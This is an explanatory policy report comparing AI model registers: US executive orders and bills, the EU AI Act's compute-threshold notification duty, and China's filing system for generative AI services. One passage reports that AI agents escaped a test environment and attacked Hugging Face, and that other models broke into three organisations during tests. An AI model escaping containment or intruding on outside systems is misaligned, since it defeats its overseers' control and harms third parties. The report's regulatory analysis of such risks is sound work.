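The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. A president can create such a duty quickly by executive order, without a vote in Congress, but the next president can end it just as quickly. Insurers and courts need records that continue for years, so an executive order is a poor way to establish a register even when it is legally sound.

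### What outsiders could have learned

Outsiders could have learned almost nothing from the reports. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The public received a count of "between zero and 15" companies, which leaves open whether there were any.

A customer could not have checked whether its supplier had filed, which McKernon and colleagues' plan would allow. A foreign government would have had to ask the US government and trust its reply.

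The secrecy restriction applied to the government, and nothing in the proposed rule stopped a developer from showing its own answers to others. An insurer could therefore have required a copy of the answers on weight security as a condition of cover, and a court might have ordered a developer to produce them. The copy would have been somewhat more trustworthy than an ordinary sales document, since lying in the original was a crime. But the insurer could not have checked the copy against the original to see whether the developer had altered it.

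Secrecy made the federal records useless to most third parties, but it may also have made them more truthful. In the earlier inequality, the gain from a false entry was small because registration did not give developers access to a market or impress customers. Developers still had some reason to conceal things, since Commerce wanted the reports partly to ensure that the defence industry had access to advanced models, and some companies might not have welcomed that attention.

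### Voluntary arrangements since 2025

The Trump administration has so far preferred to ask developers for access to their models. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before the companies share them with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, an earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days.

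This order selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than by training computation, and officials measure that ability with classified tests. Officials would learn much more about a model from testing it than from knowing how much computation was used to train it. But the Congressional Research Service points out that they will have no record of models whose developers decline to take part.

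Developers may also have reason to hesitate before reporting. The same analysis notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Developers with the most powerful models have the most to lose from disclosure, as with Hadfield's "off-switch".

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might well check a developer's records of its training runs and weights. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so nobody could compel the developer to put those records in an official register.

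### A bill to let the government see the weights

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed much stronger requirements. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needed, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training.

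A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. At $1 million a day, the fine would reach the $50 million in the earlier example after 50 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would not create a register, because developers would hand over material only when asked and nobody would have to keep a standing list of runs or holders. Officials who obtained the weights could, however, count the parameters and run the model themselves, whereas a register would leave them relying on the developer's description. But the government would then become another holder of the weights, which Hadfield and her co-authors had wanted to avoid, and the bill does not specify how the department would protect its copies.

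At least part of the testing would be classified, and the formal reports would go to the participating companies. Customers and insurers would have to rely on developers to share their reports. LegisLetter's page on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, shows no progress since it was introduced and referred to a committee on 29 September 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act's federal register

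The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill closest to a true register. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft's main sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July.

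The register would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous three years, they must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that has few customers. The computation for a model includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which removes the ambiguity in Commerce's rule about splitting a run in two.

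Starting a year after enactment, these developers could not develop, deploy or operate such a model without a current disclosure statement. Like New York's, the statement would list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the government would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The statement would not list models, training runs or holders of weights, yet a developer would have to renew it whenever ownership of a model changed.

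The penalty for a false or missing statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty for false information. At $3.65 million a year, it would still take almost 14 years to reach $50 million. This modest fine may be enough for this register, because the entries are mostly facts about ownership that other records can confirm, but it would be far too low for a register containing test results.

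More usefully, the bill would also require a developer to report unauthorised access to its weights, or their theft, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Only officials who needed these reports and states that had asked for them would have access. From 2028 Congress would receive yearly figures without company names. If Congress published them, an insurer could estimate how often thefts occur across the industry, though not how well a particular customer protects its weights.

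The bill also requires more outside checking than the 2024 rule. Developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they followed their own safety rules. The largest would also have to hire a licensed assessor and give it access to their records and staff. The assessor would report to the government at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer hiding an alarming test result would therefore have to deceive its assessor as well, which makes detection more likely. However, the assessors would check risk management, and the bill does not require them to verify the disclosure statement.

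### Whether a federal register would replace state ones

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its definition of auditing includes requirements to obtain "registration" as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if they relate to catastrophic risk. New York could argue that its register merely identifies companies, and that a duty already in its law is not new. A developer would reply that the federal definition includes registration. The wording supports both arguments, so courts would probably have to settle the dispute.

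*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill's override of state rules would take effect immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to develop. Registration has the same timing problem, because the federal duty to register would begin only a year after enactment. If the override reached New York's register, developers could go a year without having to register with anyone.

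The sponsors may yet change this part. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is unclear how that test would apply to a state register, which might require fuller entries than the federal one but carry lower fines.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president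 could veto them.

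## The European Union's notification duty and its compute threshold

Unlike the United States, the European Union legally requires developers to report their largest models to a public authority. The AI Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The duty to report covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread harm widely through the products built on them.

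### Which models a developer must report

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also put a model in the class by decision. Developers planning a training run cannot be sure how capable the model will be, but they can calculate how much compute it will use, so the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

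Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission of such a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this should work. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The steps are:

1. Before the main training run starts, the developer estimates all the computation it will use, including later fine-tuning.
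2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most.
3. If the estimate is lower, the developer monitors its actual and expected use of computation for as long as the model exists, and notifies the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.
4. The notice gives the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer estimated it.

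The Commission should therefore learn of most large runs near their start. A developer that decided on 20 April to begin a run on 1 May would have to notify the Commission by 4 May. Under the rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the same developer could have waited until 15 July.

Under the guidelines, the notice should give the amount of computation and how it was estimated, but it need not include test results or a list of who holds the weights. Developers must separately keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give some of it to companies that build products on the model. A hospital's software supplier, for example, may therefore learn more from the developer's documents than from the notice.

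### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but the developer bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because a developer of such a model has to keep assessing and reducing the risks anyway.

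The developer must comply with the rules for systemic-risk models while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, those duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. This is sensible because a developer could not gain a permanent exemption by making a false claim about a model's abilities.

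The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. If the model met the threshold, its developer is treated as having owed the extra duties since then and may be fined for failing to notify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reprint of this part of the Act. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

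A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to name the developer and give reasons and relevant facts. A developer designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

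### The public list

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires, although one may exist that has attracted little attention. The article's text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk does not set a deadline for the first edition or specify what each entry must contain, so the Commission could comply with a bare list of names.

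Developers have apparently begun reporting privately, although there is still no public list. The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, says that the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 and discussed compliance with them. Officials therefore probably know about many of these models already, but customers and insurers have no official way to look them up.

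The nearest public substitute is a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports her saying that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. This figure is somewhat more precise than the US estimate of "between zero and 15" companies, but it does not identify any models.

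Even a complete list might omit some well-known models for now. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models put on the European market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. Together, these rules seem to give a developer until August 2027 to report a version released in 2026, if the main run behind it produced a model that was already on the European market by July 2025. An insurer that didn't find the new version on the list could not conclude that the developer had broken the law.

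### What counts towards the threshold

The general rule is that a developer should count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. The guidelines apply it as follows:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main run, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot obtain, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
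| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can obtain | No |
| Tests of the model, including red-team tests | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during fine-tuning | No |
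| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It must also count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might otherwise have given those operations less weight.

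The European Commission allows the 30% margin of error described earlier because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends.

### When someone who modifies a model must report it

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

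If the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-third limit for modifications is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify this model, nearly four times the threshold for a new one, without becoming its provider. The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

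If the company doesn't know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that limit is twelve times stricter. A company that modifies models therefore has a direct legal interest in knowing how much computation the original took, which the original developer may have told only the Commission.

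Publishing the figure would solve this problem, but errors in it would then matter more. If the original developer overstated its training compute by 30%, companies relying on the entry could use 30% more compute on modifications before they thought they had to report. The guidelines do not say whether the Commission would excuse a company that had relied on such a figure in good faith.

### How a model can stay outside the register

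The counting rules leave several ways for a large run, or a model that benefits from one, to go unreported. Some are entirely lawful.

Distillation is probably the most important. It trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often on text generated by the larger one. Suppose a developer owns the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The developer then trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model generated a tenth of those tokens, using two operations per parameter for each token, generating them adds 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, even though part of the small model's ability comes from a training run that used twelve times the threshold.

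The rule on synthetic data does restrict this. If the large model had written all 10^13 tokens, generating them would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 2.6 × 10^25. But if the developer published the generated text, its total would drop back to 6 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This is a poor reason to exclude text that the developer generated and published itself, though a good one for text it found on the web. Few developers would want to give such valuable data to competitors, so the gap may matter little in practice.

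A single developer cannot stay under the 10^25 FLOP threshold by splitting a training run. The European Commission counts everything after the main run as part of the same model, so a main run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP followed by 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning counts as one model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The US rule would have left more room to argue over whether to add the two together.

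Separate companies can more easily exceed the threshold without having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another independently adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. The second company does not become the provider because it used less than a third of the original compute, so neither company has to report the result. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the total compute of the version they received, the total would grow by a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, to almost 2 × 10^25.

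The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third test is only indicative and the deciding factor is whether the modification significantly changed the model. It also considers whether the second company was really working on the first one's behalf, and treats control of the weights as an important sign of this. Two companies that arranged such a split to avoid reporting would be taking a considerable risk.

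The count excludes the computation a model does when it is used. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. A model with 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. A customer who pays for the longer version gets a thousand times as much computation per answer, but the model's training total stays the same. If the same model wrote a billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would use as much computation in 40 days as its training did, 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

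Internal use is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP purely for its own research could argue that it had nothing to report. But the guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that screens job applicants in Paris would clearly be covered, and one that writes code for a commercial product probably would be too. The case is much less clear for a model that only helps to design its successor.

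In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act exempts models at a stage when they can already cause harm outside the company testing them.

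A developer could also combine internal use with distillation by keeping a very large model in-house, training a smaller one from it and selling only the smaller one. If both arguments succeeded, neither model would appear on the list. The Commission might reply that the large model was essential to the product, but no court has yet ruled on this.

A developer outside Europe can more simply keep its model off the European market. If the developer clearly excludes Europe but another company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission treats that company as the provider. A government using the European list to count large models worldwide would miss any withheld from Europe.

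Low estimates matter most when a run's true compute is just above the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates its run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP need not report it, but with a 30% margin of error the true amount could be almost 1.29 × 10^25. A less honest developer could choose whichever method gave the lower estimate, and Erben and colleagues found that the two main methods can differ by up to a factor of two. In both cases the Commission receives no notice and does not see the estimate unless it asks, even though the margin of error can decide whether the duty applies.

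The largest developers would still find the threshold hard to avoid. A company with a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to understate its compute twelvefold to fall below it, and its staff, chip suppliers and cloud provider might know enough to contradict the figure. Models from smaller developers and distilled models are more likely to be missed. The Commission can designate such models if it notices them, which is easier for a popular public product than for a model used by one company.

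### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics think training computation is the wrong test even when developers report it accurately. Heim and Koessler defend a threshold only as a first filter. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, better training methods and more computation when the model is used can all improve a model without a larger training run. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field develops, and an index that combines computation with other measures of risk.

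Both sides accept that training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and that a regulator should look at other evidence before imposing heavy duties. They disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding which developers to look at first. For a register it probably is, at least for now, because a developer can calculate it in advance and wrongly including a model does fairly little harm. The case for relying on compute is weaker under the AI Act, where a developer whose model crosses the threshold must also test it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft.

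OpenAI's models have since become a good example for Hooker's side. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. This was an estimate, because OpenAI had not published the computation used for either model. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it could gain more by improving a smaller model after the main training run than by making that run larger. Epoch also expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

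Both models were probably well above 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold would probably have covered GPT-5. But the finding shows that, above the threshold, training compute is a bad guide to which model is more capable. An insurer that set its prices by reported FLOP would have charged more for the older and generally weaker model.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models of the day, but its compute threshold stays fixed until the European Commission changes it. As the most advanced models improve, a developer just above 10^25 FLOP will find it easier to show that its model is no longer among them. The Commission expects this and will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. But a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack can still do so after better models appear, so successful rebuttals could gradually remove from the list models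 that insurers and other governments would still want to know about.

The Commission can adjust the threshold and add benchmarks without a new act of Parliament. To improve classification methods, its Joint Research Centre (JRC) assembled a pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025. According to the JRC (2025), they produced six reports, including the study by Erben and colleagues and a general framework for categorising models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers instead, which would avoid most of the counting problems but leave the register without entries on particular models.

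### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of receiving them, sending AI companies requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29–30 August.

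The number of recipients is also slightly unclear. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies had received requests on two subjects, copyright and the safety and security of models. Mondaq's briefing gives that figure for the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen's figures, about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, fit the spokesman's total much better.

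The Commission did not name the recipients at first. The spokesman said this was because these were simple requests for information and dialogue with the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The Commission did not send questions to every developer of an advanced model, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

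The safety requests covered how companies protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) also lists questions about outside evaluators' access, what companies do about evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. An insurer covering theft would want to read the security answers, but the Commission must protect confidential business information. None of these published accounts mentions a question about the amount of training computation, so the requests may not have tested the accuracy of the figures in developers' notices.

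According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The requests were meant to get those summaries published so that authors and publishers could read them.

### Fines for misleading answers

A company that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the ceiling given earlier. The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead because, according to Mondaq, the Act's separate rules for AI systems let a company decline to answer a simple request and it risks a fine only if it answers falsely. For general-purpose models, according to the briefing, a company can also be fined for not answering.

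The maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for breaking the underlying rules, which may weaken the incentive to admit a breach. Suppose an honest answer would certainly lead to a fine of F, while a false one would lead to two fines of F if discovered, and that the Commission would discover it with probability p. An honest company would pay F and a lying one would pay 2pF on average, so a company that cared only about fines would lie whenever p was below one half. In practice, the Commission might well treat an honest company more gently, and a company caught lying would also lose its customers' trust. Still, the Commission probably needs either a good chance of detecting false answers or a clear policy of leniency towards companies that admit a breach.

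The Commission has some means of detection. It can demand access to a model and test it, which would help to check a claim about the model's abilities but would not reveal how much computation its training used. Mätzler also mentions new channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who knows the true size of a run may be the Commission's best source for that figure.

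Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people might be enough to question ten companies closely, but probably not to audit the records of every training run near the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three policy organisations, including The Future Society, object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

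### What the requests have produced so far

By 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible. There has apparently been no fine or order to withdraw a model.

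The follow-up gives some early evidence of how complete compulsory reports are. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But the Commission did not have an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly, she said, because companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A larger fine for false statements would not have produced those missing reports, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

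## China's filing system for generative AI services

Chinese officials test a generative AI service before its provider may offer it to the public, whereas the European Commission relies mainly on what developers report. The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

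### Which services must file

CAC's Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They also cover companies that sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API). Under Article 17, a provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people socially. The Measures define neither phrase and set no compute threshold. A company may therefore have to file for a public chatbot that runs on a small model, but does not have to file for a much larger model kept in its laboratory.

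Providers face two separate filings, which are easy to confuse. An older set of rules, in force since 2022, requires them to file their algorithms within ten working days of launch. The filing for large models comes before launch and takes much more work. Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the process:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the regulator.
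2. It carries out its own security assessment and prepares its documents and test accounts.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, then resubmits.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

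The documents include the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must supply some test accounts with its extra content filters on and others with them off, so officials can check whether the model's output is acceptable without the filters.

In February 2026, Beijing officials said the average filing time had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

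The Measures do not describe these tests or mention a power to refuse filings. But officials can refuse them, which makes this a licensing system in Guha and colleagues' terms.

### What the test measures

The most detailed public account of the test is *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) that has been in force since November 2025. Supporting filing is one of the purposes given in its introduction. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", from inciting subversion of the state to violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

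The company writes banks of questions and samples from them:

| What the company tests | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

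The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to answer anything controversial. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, and the model must answer nearly all of them.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Ordinary users would probably see fewer, because the company chooses these questions to provoke bad answers.

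A more serious weakness is that the company writes the test questions. The standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and does not require the test to use different ones, so a company could score well by teaching its model the answers. The main protection against this is the officials' own testing, but the Guangzhou guide does not give the questions or pass marks they use.

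The standard may do more to make developers' records on training data reliable. A company must keep collection records for data it gathers itself and contracts for data it buys, and whoever carries out the assessment checks a sample of them, including at least 10% of the records of data purchases. A court hearing a copyright case might find these records useful. However, the standard is only recommended. *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, adds a note expressing doubt that the standard's stricter parts are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

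### Registration of services built on a filed model

A travel company that adds a chatbot to its app by calling a filed model needs only a lighter procedure called registration. The company applies to the regulator's local office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. If the application succeeds, the company receives an "online number" instead of a filing number.

The boundary between the two procedures is unclear for companies that modify a model. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a legal analysis from 2026, advises that writing instructions for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents would not normally require a new filing. Substantial retraining might require one if it produces a distinct model that the company controls. China has no numerical test like the European Commission's one-third rule, so companies have to weigh factors such as whether the weights changed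 and who controls the result. A company that wants the easier procedure has a reason to describe its retraining as minor.

### What the public lists contain

CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records totals of 302 and 105 at the end of 2024. The filed services include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot.

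These totals do not show how many models or companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They are much larger than the European figures, mainly because China selects services by their audience and includes many small ones.

The first list, published in April 2024, gave each model's name, the company that filed it, its region and its filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. A Peking University form for campus AI projects also asks for the filing date, so project staff are apparently expected to be able to find it. The lists do not give the training computation, the test results or the location of the weights. The separate register of algorithms adds a short public description of how each algorithm works and what it is for. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* argues that such registration data can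 reveal a lot about the country's AI developers, because few other sources cover so many of them.

An entry may also describe a service that has since changed. The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Developers often update their models, so most updates probably never reach the register. The standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update, and a major change may require an amended filing, according to Mondaq's analysis. A customer who looks up a number can therefore confirm only that some version of the service once passed, which may not be the current version.

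### How the number works as permission

A provider must display the name of the model it uses, with the filing or online number, in a prominent place or on the product's information page. Anyone can check the number against the official list, so app stores and business partners can easily refuse unfiled services, much as they could under the proposed US ban on using unregistered models.

App stores began to act before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading operator removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun. The operator told the developers that their apps lacked the permits required under China's earlier rules on synthetic content.

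Other organisations also check filings. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), the form for campus projects, asks anyone who has adapted an existing model whether it has been filed, by whom and under what number. Mondaq's analysis advises companies to keep a record of their supplier's filing rather than rely on a salesperson's assurance.

The filing number is valuable to a developer because it allows access to the whole Chinese public market, and because other companies can use the lighter procedure only if they build on a filed model. This makes G large in the earlier inequality. The Measures set no specific penalty for a false filing and leave most violations to older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the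 case is serious.

The Measures also give a company no special defence if it chose a supplier because of the supplier's filing number and the filing turns out to be false. According to Mondaq's analysis, a filing does not certify that a product is lawful in every respect.

### Unfiled services and false numbers

HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reports that the CAC announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI on 30 April 2026, with failure to file or register first on its list of targets. The law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products by July. But the first phase covered seven kinds of problem, including unsafe training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, so it is unclear from this figure how many of those products were unfiled.

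The campaign seems to have persuaded more companies to file. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, and Mondaq's analysis gives 868 and 530 on 30 April 2026. The monthly averages rose from 30 new filings and 24 new registrations in those four months to about 63 and 71 over the next six. Some of this growth surely came from the spread of AI products, but such a sharp rise right after the announcement suggests that many companies had been putting off the paperwork.

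Published cases mostly involve missing assessments. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reproduces ten recent enforcement cases on cybersecurity, data and AI that the CAC publicised in September. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites without the required security assessment, passing users' questions to several large models. Officials warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. Officials in Sichuan took down a small chat and image program that had neither an assessment nor the required labels on its output. The account mentions no fine in either case.

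None of the ten cases involves a false or borrowed filing number, and there seems to be little good public evidence of how common they are. The closest cases involve imitating another company's brand. UDN's *陸多家企業模仿DeepSeek、ChatGPT產品 官方整頓AI仿冒火速開鍘* describes a company that sold access to OpenAI's model through an account called "ChatGPT Online", with a logo closely resembling OpenAI's. Officials in Shanghai fined it 63,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) under competition law, not the filing rules.

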